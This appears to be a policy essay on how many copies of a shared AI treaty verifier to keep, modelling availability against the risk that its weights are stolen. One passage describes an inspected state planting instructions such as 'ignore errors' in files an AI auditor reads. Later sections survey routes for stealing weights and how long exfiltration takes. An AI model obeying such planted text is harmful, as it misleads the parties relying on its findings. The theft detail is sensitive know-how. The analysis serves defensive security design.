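# How many copies of a shared AI verifier to keep: availability against theft risk

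## What a shared AI verifier is and what its custodians must protect

A shared AI verifier is an AI model that rival parties agree to rely on to judge whether each of them keeps an agreement. The parties might be states that have promised not to train certain kinds of AI, or not to use AI for certain purposes, and that have no reason to trust each other to comply. No state or institution has announced such a verifier, so how many copies to keep is still a design question. Whoever controls the place that holds the only copy can lock the other parties out, but keeping copies in more places gives thieves and saboteurs more targets.

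Suppose two rival states, A and B, have signed an agreement of this kind, and a neutral body, N, has offered to help. A custodian is a state, body or firm that physically holds a copy of the model or a share of the key that unlocks one. A, B and N could all be custodians. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a technical secretariat that could serve as N. Both sides would govern it, and it would receive narrowly specified records of how each side uses its AI chips.

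### What the custodians hold and what the verifier does

The custodians must protect a file of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the AI model does its task well. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) uses small models of 7 to 9 billion weights each, and the leading models are far larger. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Like any other file, the weights can be copied perfectly, so a thief can take a copy and leave the original in place.

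Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* lists rules that states such as A and B might adopt. They might have to report every AI system during and after training, deploy only models that have passed agreed tests, and keep AI away from banned uses such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Ordinary software can check whether a model is on an approved list. Checking whether a model's outputs amount to a banned use is a job for an AI, because it takes judgement and Cankaya expects to screen millions of pieces of computing work a day, even when inspectors look only at random samples.

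The research literature uses "verifier" differently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a "Prover" that tries to show it complies and a "Verifier", which may be a government body or a third party, that checks the claim. When B inspects A, B is the Verifier in that sense, and the shared AI verifier is the instrument B uses to do the reading.

### Why rivals might prefer a model to human inspectors

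States have usually checked each other's compliance by sending people. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and x-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American output in Utah. Those inspectors needed to know only whether a container held a missile. To judge what a data centre has been computing, an inspector would have to read code, training data and customers' conversations, and an inspector from one state who reads another's secrets has in effect taken them home. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the transparency-security tradeoff, because states believe that the openness that would prove their compliance also makes them less secure. It treats the tradeoff as the central political challenge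 for some of the agreements it examines.

Unlike a human inspector, a model can be made to forget what it has seen, because its operators can wipe its memory or cut its power after each session. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives credible commitment to erasing private information as an example of how an AI system could earn trust. Operators can also restrict the model's output. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built an AI auditor that reads a private collection of files and can return only true, false, unsure or error, and tried it on the code behind 21 published computer science papers. Each answer carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so a session of 40 questions can leak at most 80 bits, which is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit key, let alone a model's weights. Cankaya cites an older precedent from nuclear arms control that used no AI. The system, called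 CIVET, used simple hardware that both sides could inspect to analyse detector readings from warheads, and gave inspectors only a go or a no-go.

This arrangement gives A a new way to cheat. Because A supplies the files, it can plant instructions in them for the model, such as "ignore errors". Rowstron accepts that the auditor would do its job worse if it avoided reading such text, and relies on a signed record of everything the model read to expose the trick afterwards. It is doubtful that this would deter a state if the false finding had already served its purpose by then.

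### Who holds the model in the published proposals

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a capable enough model could serve as the trusted third party to whom people who distrust each other hand their secrets. Everyone agrees beforehand on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores its customers' data safely. The model reads the code and the database and may output only YES or NO. The model must keep no memory between uses, information must flow only along agreed paths, and the model must be both trustworthy and good enough for the task. Shumailov and colleagues concede that these guarantees are weaker than the mathematical proofs behind cryptography.

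The paper leaves open who should run the model. It finds no established standard and suggests a neutral host that all participants trust, which is N in the running case. It also allows that the host might have limited authority to decide which queries to run, and so could refuse a query.

Duddu and He built the first working version of the idea. Their model runs on a server that none of the parties trusts, inside a trusted execution environment, a region of the hardware that the server's owner cannot read. The hardware computes a hash of the weights (a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes) and signs it, so every party can check which model gave the answer. Hashing took about a minute per model. Without added defences, models under hostile questioning repeated secret inputs word for word in 49 to 100 per cent of their answers, depending on the model and task. Two defences cut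 the rate to at most 4 per cent.

All of this requires the parties to trust the chip maker, which is a lot to ask of rival states. Cankaya thinks it unlikely that rivals will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone their own. Cankaya's design therefore avoids relying on any chip that both sides must trust. It places three small clusters of machines in a sealed environment inside the inspected data centre. A trusts one cluster, B trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. When B challenges some past activity, A feeds in the records, each cluster examines them separately, and nothing leaves the environment unless the verdicts agree. The examining software may include AI "inspector agents", but Cankaya does not prescribe a particular model. Cankaya presents the scheme as a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes.

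Other designs move the evidence to a separate building. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose fitting the cables of A's data centre with devices that send B only hashes of the traffic. B can later challenge any hash, and A must then deliver the matching data to a facility that B trusts to evaluate it but that never shows B the data. If A misreported one record per thousand, 3,200 random challenges would catch it with 96 per cent confidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar "mutually trusted data center", possibly with on-site staff who have little outside contact. It rates the feasibility as medium and estimates that the facility is one to six years off. Harack and colleagues also propose a data centre that both sides have verified.

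These designs mostly don't address how many copies of the model should exist. Shumailov and colleagues mention availability briefly, under error handling. Duddu and He vary the number of parties and the size of the database, but not the number of copies. Cankaya comes closest, remarking that more evaluation facilities mean more points from which information could leak. That remark is about the inspected state's data, however, and the verifier's weights are a separate secret with a different owner.

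The number of copies still depends a good deal on where the verifier runs. Suppose A and B each have ten monitored data centres, every data centre contains a sealed environment of Cankaya's type, and all three clusters in each environment run the same agreed model. Sixty copies would then be running, thirty in each state. With a single facility under N, one copy could be enough.

### Availability, confidentiality and integrity

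Availability means that the parties can use the verifier when they need it. A fire at N's building would make the verifier unavailable, and so would an order from N's government to switch the machines off. The order is a case of denial, a custodian's deliberate refusal or obstruction of access. Engineers who plan for accidents tend to put a spare next door, which may survive the fire but doesn't protect against denial, because N's government can order both switched off.

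Confidentiality means that nobody obtains the weights without authorization. Most published designs aim to protect the secrecy of A's files, but the weights need protection too, because a state that holds them can practise deceiving the model in private until it finds an input that works. Shumailov and colleagues raise this problem for open models, whose weights anyone can download. They also point out that fully checking a model inside trusted hardware is impractical or impossible unless the model is open, so the openness that allows full checking also exposes the model to this attack. If A and B published the weights, theft would no longer matter and anyone could keep a copy, but each side could search for the model's blind spots for as long as it wanted. The number of copies is a hard problem only if they keep the weights secret.

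Integrity means that the weights in use are the ones the parties agreed on. If someone at N altered the model to overlook one sort of violation by A, the verifier would still be available and nobody would have stolen anything, but B would receive false findings and believe them. A hash like the one Duddu and He use would reveal the change if B trusts the machine that computes it, but it would not reveal a flaw that was already in the weights when both sides approved them.

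How exposed a copy is also depends on whether it is encrypted. A plain copy is one that its holder can read and run without anyone's help. If N has a plain copy, neither A nor B can stop N from using it, and a thief who gets into N's vault gets a working verifier. An encrypted copy cannot be read or run without a key that someone keeps elsewhere. N can store, lose or destroy the encrypted copy but cannot use it, and neither can a thief who takes only the file.

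A live site is a place where the verifier is running. Its machines hold the weights in decrypted form, even if the files on its disks are encrypted. Protective hardware reduces this exposure but does not eliminate it. Shumailov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that two of Nvidia's main AI processors, the H100 and H200, had no mechanism to keep the contents of their memory confidential. An arrangement with five encrypted copies and one live site has six copies of the weights, but only the live site can answer questions immediately.

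### Denial on the day of an inspection

Suppose the only live site is in A. B suspects A of a secret training run and asks for an inspection. The same day, A shuts the site and blames a fault in the cooling system.

B cannot tell whether the fault is real. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A technical failure does not show what caused it, and a cheat who can plausibly claim a malfunction has less to fear. If B treats every breakdown as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse over false alarms. Cankaya's remedy is a procedure, agreed in advance, that obliges the parties to disclose more and more until they can attribute the event to error or malice. This takes time, and meanwhile A has what it wanted. A can also reopen the site whenever it wishes to inspect B.

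How much the delay harms B depends on the evidence. In Cankaya's scheme, B already holds hashes of A's past traffic, so A cannot alter its records undetected while the site is closed. B can demand the records once the site reopens, and a missing record counts as a failed challenge. If the offence is already over, a month's closure may do little more than make B wait, but if the training run is still going on, a month may be long enough for A to finish it. The parties therefore have to specify in the agreement how many hours or days "when they need it" means in the definition of availability.

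If N also has a live site, the story about the cooling system no longer helps A, because B can ask N to run the check. But N's copy still needs A's records, and in Cankaya's design confidential data never leaves the monitored facility, even in encrypted form. Rowstron's protocol gives the inspected party similar control, since that party starts the auditor and issues the token that admits the other side. A can therefore refuse under either design. With a second live site outside its control and an agreed way to get the records there, however, A would have to refuse openly by withholding its records, and could not pass the refusal off as a breakdown of the verifier.

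## How the number of copies changes the odds of loss and of theft

With a second live site, A can no longer use the cooling system as an excuse, but thieves have a second place to steal the weights. Designers of storage systems have long known about this tradeoff. Stanton wrote in *Securing Data in Storage* that availability and confidentiality conflict to a degree, and that spreading more pieces of a file over more servers makes the file easier to recover but increases "the potential for theft". The two effects differ greatly in size, and the difference can be calculated with elementary probability.

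### When trouble at one site tells nothing about the others

Suppose the parties keep one plain copy at each of n live sites, and any site can carry out an inspection alone. Let d be the chance that a given site is unusable on the day of an inspection, whether through accident or denial. Let q be the chance that someone steals the weights from a given site within a year. Suppose the sites are independent, meaning that trouble at one does not change the chance of trouble at another.

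The verifier is unavailable only if all n sites are unusable at once, which has probability dⁿ. But a thief needs only one copy. The chance that every site keeps its weights safe is (1−q)ⁿ, so the chance that a thief succeeds somewhere is 1−(1−q)ⁿ, or about nq when q is small. Each extra copy therefore multiplies the risk of unavailability by d and adds roughly q to the risk of theft.

The table gives both risks for illustrative values of d = 10 per cent and q = 2 per cent. To compare the risks, the parties have to put them on one scale. Each of the last three columns therefore gives the sum of the two chances, each multiplied by how bad the loss would be, with the milder loss counted as 1.

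| Copies | Every site unusable | Theft from at least one site | Total if equally bad | Total if theft is ten times worse | Total if unavailability is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 12.0 | **30.0** | 102.0 |
| 2 | 1% | 3.96% | **5.0** | 40.6 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.88% | 6.0 | 58.9 | **6.9** |
| 4 | 0.01% | 7.76% | 7.8 | 77.6 | 7.9 |

Two copies are best if theft and unavailability are equally bad, one if theft is ten times worse, and three if unavailability is ten times worse. A and B may disagree about which column applies. A state that expects its rival to obstruct inspections will want more copies than a state that mainly fears a rival practising on stolen weights.

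The second copy lowers the chance of unavailability by d − d² = d(1−d), which is 9 percentage points here, and raises the chance of theft by q(1−q), or 1.96 points. Since 9 / 1.96 ≈ 4.6, the second copy is not worth keeping if theft is more than about 4.6 times as bad as unavailability. By the same reasoning, a third copy is worth keeping only if unavailability is at least 2.1 times as bad as theft, and a fourth only if it is at least about 21 times as bad. How bad unavailability must be relative to theft rises roughly tenfold with each copy, because each one leaves only a tenth as much unavailability for the next to remove.

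These ratios assume one inspection a year. With monthly inspections, a second copy cuts the expected number of missed inspections from 1.2 a year to 0.12, and theft would have to be about 55 times as bad as a single missed inspection before the second copy did more harm than good. The risk of theft also accumulates over time, because a thief keeps the weights permanently, whereas a closed site can reopen. At 2 per cent a year per site, the chance that a thief has the weights after ten years is 18 per cent with one site and 33 per cent with two, unless the parties replace the verifier with a new model before then.

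The formula dⁿ also holds only if any one working copy is enough. In Cankaya's sealed environment all three clusters must agree, so one broken cluster stops the inspection. If each cluster is down 10 per cent of the time, the environment is down 1 − 0.9³ = 27 per cent of the time. Three copies arranged this way increase the risks of both loss and theft, though they may still be worth having as protection against tampering.

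### Zlatić's combined score

Zlatić (2026), in *Robust secret storage in networks*, put the two risks into a single score. Zlatić considers a secret in several pieces, all of them necessary, and asks where on a network of computers to put them. Survivability, S, is the chance that the whole secret is still available in some connected part of the network after a failure that knocks out each computer with probability p. Hackability, H, is the chance that a hacker who breaks into each computer with probability q collects every piece. The score is

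αS + (1−α)(1−H),

where α is the chance that a harmful event, when one comes, is a failure and not a hack. The score is therefore the probability that the secret comes through the event neither lost nor stolen.

Plain copies are the extreme case in which every computer holds every piece. Then S = 1−pⁿ and H = 1−(1−q)ⁿ, as before. With p = 10 per cent, q = 2 per cent and α = 50 per cent, the score is 94.0 per cent for one copy, 97.5 per cent for two and 97.0 per cent for three. A second copy improves the score whenever α is above about 18 per cent. This threshold matches the earlier figure of 4.6, because hacks are about 4.6 times as common as failures when α is 18 per cent.

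The parameter α measures only how often each kind of event happens, not how much harm it does. The score gives a lost secret and a stolen one equal weight, so parties who think theft is ten times worse than loss would have to multiply the second term by ten. With α at 50 per cent, they would then go back to one copy.

In Zlatić's model, if the parties put half of the secret at each of two connected sites, S falls to 81 per cent and H to 0.04 per cent. Both fall from their single-copy values by exactly as much as a second plain copy would raise them. Halves therefore beat a single plain copy when α is below 18 per cent, and two plain copies beat it when α is above that. Threshold schemes, which need only some of the pieces, fall between halves and plain copies, and Zlatić leaves them for later work.

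On a large network the score is hard to compute because the number of combinations of working and broken computers grows too fast. Zlatić proposed two shortcuts that use only information about each computer's neighbourhood, though plain copies don't need them. He tested the shortcuts on random networks of 8 to 16 computers, small enough to calculate the score exactly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cruder shortcut was wrong by 0.008 to 0.032 on average, and the finer one by less than 0.001. These tests support the shortcuts, but they aren't evidence that real failures and hacks follow the model.

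The other omissions matter more for a treaty. In the basic model, breaking into one computer does not make its neighbours easier to break into, failures do not spread, and distance has no effect. Zlatić acknowledges these omissions and notes that the survival formula could include joint probabilities if someone had the data. Until then, the score depends on the same assumption of independence as the table.

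### Outages that close every site

A common-cause failure is one event that disables or exposes several copies at once. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a study of control systems in nuclear power plants, distinguishes the cause of such a failure from the coupling factor that lets the cause reach several components. For example, the cause might be a faulty software update, and the coupling factor might be that every site installs the same updates.

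Reliability engineers usually measure the coupling with the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures caused by events that take down the whole group. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, give generic values of 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values where components share their environment, design or maintenance. They call 20 per cent "poorly separated" and 50 per cent "stressed".

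Take β = 10 per cent, the top of the range for good equipment. Of each site's 10 per cent chance of being unusable, 1 point now comes from events that close every site and 9 points from local trouble. The chance that all n sites are unusable is approximately

βd + ((1−β)d)ⁿ,

which gives 10 per cent for one copy, 1.81 for two, 1.07 for three and 1.01 for four. Copies can shrink the second term as far as the parties like, but unavailability never falls below βd, here 1 per cent. With four copies, the independent formula was too optimistic by a factor of about a hundred. *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* contains the same warning about failure estimates in general: even small correlations can make them "wildly optimistic".

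The best number of copies stays at two, one and three in the table's three cases, because the floor is the same however many copies there are. The parties get less benefit from their copies, and reducing β is a better use of their effort than adding a site. With three sites, halving β cuts unavailability from 1.07 to 0.59 per cent and adds no theft risk. A fourth site would cut it only to 1.01 per cent and would add nearly 2 percentage points of theft risk.

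The floor depends on the assumption that a shared event closes every site. Lagos and Ávila also model shocks that hit each site separately with some probability. Suppose that 10 per cent of one site's failures also take down any given other site. If shared events always hit every site, 10 per cent of the first site's failures also take down two others. If a shock hits each site separately, their formulas imply that only 1 per cent do. A third copy is worth much more in the second case, but the parties cannot tell which case they are in from a record of how pairs of sites fail together.

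Data from real networks lie in between. Nath, Yu and colleagues (2006), in *Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems*, replayed the recorded failures of three networks, including a research network with 277 machines on average. About 99 per cent of the failure events were small, but the rare large ones caused most of the unavailability. In one design, which needed any 16 of 32 pieces of a file, removing every small event from the record left unavailability unchanged. Where a file needed half of its pieces, going from 20 pieces to 60 cut unavailability by a factor of about three at most. Designs that needed only four pieces did not show these diminishing returns, which is encouraging for plain copies, since one is enough. Four plain copies also did about a hundred times better than a design that needed any 8 of 16 pieces, although the formula that assumes independent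 failures had favoured the 8-of-16 design. These networks had many machines, mostly with similar software, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to three or four guarded sites.

*A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, by Baker, Shah and colleagues, uses a different model, in which one failure makes the next come sooner. Its formula implies that an extra disk copy multiplies the expected time before data loss by about four million if failures are independent, but only by ten at the strongest correlation the paper considers. The paper also lists ordinary ways that copies can be lost together. An administrator with access to every copy can erase them all by mistake, and if every copy uses the same encryption key, losing the key makes them all useless. After the attacks of September 2001 in New York, a backup data centre across the river took over correctly from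 one that had been destroyed, but staff could not reach it through the chaos in the streets, and it eventually could not keep running unattended.

In a much larger example, wartime drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain within days, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Amazon groups its data centres into availability zones and keeps the zones apart so that one accident should not close several. But the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), exceeded what Amazon's multi-zone services are designed to withstand. Six months later, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the UAE (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran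 Strikes*, 2026). Most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

Haranas adds that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The sites therefore shared an owner the attacker was targeting, as well as a location. Even if copies of a shared verifier had different cooling systems and power supplies, a state that wanted to stop an inspection would have a reason to attack every copy it could reach. Beta factors for industrial equipment do not account for this, so 10 per cent is probably too low for hostile acts.

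### Thefts through a flaw that every site shares

Thefts can have a common cause as well. If every site runs the same software, a thief who finds a way into one may have found a way into all of them. Let s be the share of each site's theft risk that comes from such common flaws. For small q, the chance that a thief gets the weights from at least one site is then about

sq + n(1−s)q.

With q = 2 per cent and s = 50 per cent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is about 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent for one to four copies, compared with 2, 3.96, 5.88 and 7.76 per cent for independent sites. If all the theft risk came from common flaws, it would stay at 2 per cent regardless of the number of copies. Correlation therefore reduces the theft risk that each spare adds. With s at 50 per cent, theft would have to be about nine times as bad as unavailability before a second copy stopped being worthwhile,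 compared with 4.6 times for independent sites.

The drawback is that one flaw exposes every site. The chance that thieves break into all four sites in a year is about one in six million if the sites are independent, and about one in a hundred with s at 50 per cent. This makes no difference to confidentiality, because a thief gains nothing by taking the same file twice, but it does endanger the verifier's other functions. An intruder who can read the weights at every site may also be able to alter them or shut the machines down. Even if the intruder only reads the weights, the custodians will probably have to close every site while they repair the flaw, leaving no spare to cover the outage.

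Varying the software across sites, by contrast, improves availability but lets a thief attack whichever software is weakest. Nath and colleagues describe an earlier system that put copies on machines with different software so that one virus could not take them all down. Suppose that identical software at two sites raises β from 10 to 50 per cent and s from zero to 50 per cent. Unavailability rises from 1.81 to 5.25 per cent, and the risk of theft falls from 3.96 to about 3 per cent. With these figures, identical software is the better choice only if theft is more than about 3.5 times as bad as unavailability.

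### How far a treaty body could rely on the figures

Zlatić assumes that p, q and α can come from historical statistics. A treaty body would have no such statistics, because no shared verifier has ever existed. It could learn something about fires and power cuts from the records of commercial data centres, but little about governments that close a site on purpose.

Denial also makes d depend on when B asks for an inspection. B is most likely to ask when it suspects A, which is also when A has most reason to close its own site. Suppose N's site is unusable 10 per cent of the time, and A would close its own site nine times out of ten when it had something to hide. In those cases, adding A's site to N's lowers the chance that B has no usable site only from 10 to 9 per cent, while adding nearly 2 points of theft risk.

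The theft figure is even less well supported. Xu and Xu (2016), in *An Extended Stochastic Model for Quantitative Security Analysis of Networked Systems*, call measuring security one of their field's decades-old open problems, and they list independence among the strong assumptions of earlier work. Records of past thefts are a poor guide because a successful thief may leave no trace. Thieves also choose their targets. If they attack only the weakest site, an extra copy adds little risk when its site is at least as well guarded as the others, but a great deal when it is not.

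As for β, *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally have plenty of data on how often single components fail but very little on how often they fail together. This is true even of industrial equipment, where there are far more failures to study than any treaty body would see.

Nobody knows the true values of d and q, so it makes sense to consider a wide range: d from 1 to 30 per cent and q from 0.2 to 10 per cent, with independent sites. At one extreme, a second copy is worth keeping unless theft is more than 105 times as bad as unavailability. At the other, it isn't worth keeping even if theft is only a fifth as bad. No general argument can therefore settle the choice between one plain copy and two. The parties have to decide how bad theft and unavailability would each be and how far they trust the sites.

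The case against keeping many plain copies is much firmer. Across the same ranges, the best number is between one and five if the two losses are equally bad, and at most seven if unavailability is ten times worse. Common causes strengthen the case. With three copies and d at 10 per cent, events that close every site account for half of the remaining unavailability when β is only 1 per cent, and more than nine tenths when β is 10 per cent. With sixty copies, as in the example of twenty data centres, the yearly chance of a theft would be 70 per cent at q = 2 per cent, and 11 per cent if every site were ten times safer.

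## How an extra copy gets stolen

So far we have assumed that q, the yearly chance that someone steals the weights from one site, is 2 per cent. The real figure depends on how a thief could get at a copy, and much of the work on that question starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research institute RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 routes by which an attacker could obtain a model's weights. It included a route if its researchers found a real attack that had used it, or if enough of the experts vouched for it. The routes range from guessing a password to bribing an engineer to seizing the building with soldiers.

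RAND also sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level for each. A site at Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 extends this to the standard operations of the leading intelligence agencies, which can each run more than a hundred a year, and SL5 to the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority. A state that fears what the verifier might find has good reason to make stealing it a top priority, so the custodians would need SL5 or close to it.

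One of the 38 routes is "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". RAND warns that such copies "may not be monitored or secured as thoroughly as the 'main copy.'" Some are made deliberately, for instance for a research team, and others are forgotten leftovers. RAND's examples come from outside AI. An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept personal data on 17.5 million people on a laptop, and someone stole it. A Heathrow employee dropped a memory stick in the street with the airport's security plans on it. RAND treats extra copies as a separate route because a thief who finds a weakly protected copy can ignore the defences around the main one.

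At SL2, RAND recommends keeping all copies on "a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems", because an organisation cannot control copies it has lost track of. At SL3, it recommends keeping them in "a small number of centrally managed locations". Several people, including a senior executive, must also approve each new full copy, and no more than 20 people may have the ability to make one. RAND sets no maximum number of copies, and at SL4 it allows several protected sites to hold one each. Its advice therefore counts against untracked or badly guarded copies, but leaves open whether a treaty body should keep one well-guarded copy or three.

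### The state of protection in 2026

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach Security Level 5 (SL5). Nevo, who led the RAND study, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of a leading AI model and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo proposed starting with small pilot sites that run finished models and do not train new ones, which is the kind of site a shared verifier would need.

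Since then, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has set out draft requirements for such sites. It was written for a non-profit task force that works with security engineers from the leading AI companies, and is meant to let those companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The requirements assume an attacker with several years, up to a billion dollars and the equivalent of 1,000 experts.

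The draft centres on the weight enclave, an isolated group of machines that holds the weights and runs only software the operator has tested and signed. Each enclave sits in a single building and has no connection to outside networks. A physical limit on outgoing data makes it impractical to send the weights out over a cable, and anything above the limit has to leave on encrypted physical media. Two authorised people must approve sensitive operations. An operator may have several enclaves in different buildings but may not link them directly by network. The draft thus permits extra copies, provided each has the full set of protections.

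RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design that could be built today with proven technology. It divides the site into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data through in one direction only. Mathematical proofs check that the critical components behave as specified. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but not for general use. These limits could be less of a problem for a verifier than for a commercial service, since the parties would want the verifier's software to stay fixed anyway. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the claim that the design reaches SL5 has not yet been tested in a real building.

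The American standards agency NIST has drafted a security analysis of ordinary AI data centres, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026; Special Publication 800-239). The draft names model theft as a major threat and mentions limits on data flow for some high-security sites. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, the staff and the suppliers to a related project. A custodian who followed it fully would still need other protection against many of RAND's 38 routes.

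Protection at this level also makes a site less available. In RAND's 2024 version of SL5, technicians may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault, and there is no backup way to recover a lost key. Suppose such rules cut a site's yearly theft risk from 2 to 0.5 per cent, but raise the chance that the site is unusable from 10 to 20 per cent. A second copy then removes 16 percentage points of unavailability and adds about 0.5 points of theft risk. The second copy is worth keeping unless theft is more than about 32 times as bad as unavailability, compared with 4.6 times under the earlier figures. Strict security at each site therefore strengthens the case for a second copy.

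### What one more site adds

Each site needs people who have access to the weights. RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a serious risk but disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted on a limit in the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. Suppose each site has 20 people who could steal the weights acting alone, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year. The annual risk of theft by staff is then about 2 per cent with one site (1 − 0.999²⁰) and 5.8 per cent with three (1 − 0.999⁶⁰).

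Dual authorization greatly reduces these figures if accomplices turn independently. Twenty people form 190 pairs, so if a theft needs two of them, the yearly risk at one site is about 190 × 0.001², or 0.02 per cent. Real accomplices are rarely independent, though. A government can pressure two of its citizens as easily as one, and RAND cites a report that Russia threatened to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers to make them spy. A recruiter who claims to be campaigning for openness might also win over an engineer who would never knowingly help a rival state.

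Finding enough defenders is as much of a problem as insiders. At SL4, RAND expects a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of whom have dealt with state attackers first-hand. If A, B and N each guarded a site and refused to share staff, they would need about 300 people, at least 30 of them with that experience. Extra sites also stretch a fixed budget. Suppose a site's theft risk is inversely proportional to what the parties spend on guarding it, and is 2 per cent when one site gets the whole budget. If they split that budget equally between two sites, the risk at each rises to 4 per cent and the combined risk to 7.8 per cent, about twice the 3.96 per cent for two fully funded sites. If they split it among three, the combined risk reaches 17 per cent.

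Attackers can also break into the new site's machines through software flaws that the makers don't know about. RAND notes that a defence can work against an attacker with two such flaws and fail against one with fifty. It therefore calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Hardware remains a weak point. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, still depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial chip makers do not claim their chips resist physical attack.

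Suppliers bring in risks that the custodian may never see. Thieves who stole customers' data from the American retailer Target first broke into a heating and ventilation contractor. According to press reports that RAND cites, the attackers who used Stuxnet to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme set up front companies and attacked five suppliers to get one mechanic with a memory stick into the plant. A site needs cooling, power, locks and cables as well as chips. Buying these from the old site's suppliers adds few new companies but exposes both sites to the same suppliers' flaws, while buying from other firms gives the custodian a second list of companies to vet.

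Finally, the host has physical possession of the machine, so it doesn't need to break in. RAND finds that someone with physical access to a machine can usually get the data on it. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because an intruder can plant a device that records the key the next time a legitimate user types it. RAND's assessments mostly assume a foreign state working in secret, and it warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose security services act against organisations on their own soil. A host can also use open force. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

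The risk that A steals from a live site in A therefore depends less on guards and locks than on whether A's government thinks the weights are worth the consequences of getting caught. Thiergart and colleagues suggest chips that erase their secrets when someone tampers with them. With such chips, some attempted thefts would instead cause outages, which the parties can at least see and repair.

### Moving the weights to the new site

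Transferring the verifier to a second site creates a risk of theft separate from the risk of storing it there. Someone at the first site must export the entire file, which the site's defences are meant to prevent. The file then travels to the second site, where someone has to load it.

If the extra copy travels by network, an eavesdropper can record it. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary of the NIST draft by the law firm Wiley Rein, mentions this danger for data centres that train a model together over public networks. If the copy is encrypted, the eavesdropper gets only scrambled data, but can store it and read it if the key ever leaks. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether long-distance links can withstand a capable state, even with several encryption devices in a row, so their rule is that large transfers go on physical media.

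An encrypted drive sent by courier can be stolen on the road or inspected at a border. The parties can reduce the danger by sending the key separately, and only after the second site has confirmed that the drive arrived intact. If the drive is stolen before then, the thief can't read it, and the parties can cancel that key and start again. Leftover copies may be a bigger danger than the journey. RAND mentions files that remain after training and companies that failed to destroy data on drives before throwing them away. Each delivery can leave a temporary file at either end as well as the drive itself, so the agreement should specify who destroys them and who watches it being done.

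### How long a thief needs

In 2024, RAND put the size of some leading models at a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second link can move that much data in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, so guards who take an hour to react to an alarm would find the weights gone. This is why both RAND and Thiergart and colleagues want hardware that caps outgoing data, which works even if nobody has noticed the thief.

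RAND suggests several caps on how much data can leave. Researchers might use a server that returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At SL4, the total data leaving a site each year should be no more than a small share of the size of the weights, such as 5 per cent (50 gigabytes for a terabyte of weights). At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave an isolated network, and several people must approve each extraction.

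A thief may not need the whole file. According to RAND, a model can still work decently with only 4 bits per weight, and in models built from many specialised parts, a quarter of the weights might be enough to give dangerous abilities. RAND advises defenders to assume that the useful part is a tenth of the full size or less. The table shows how long a theft would take if it used all the permitted flow. The last column is for a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, about the size of the models Duddu and He tested.

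| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | A useful tenth (100 gigabytes) | Small model (16 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 50 gigabytes a month | 20 months | 2 months | 10 days |
| 50 gigabytes a year | 20 years | 2 years | 4 months |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years | 4.6 years |
| 250 kilobytes a day | 11,000 years | 1,100 years | 175 years |

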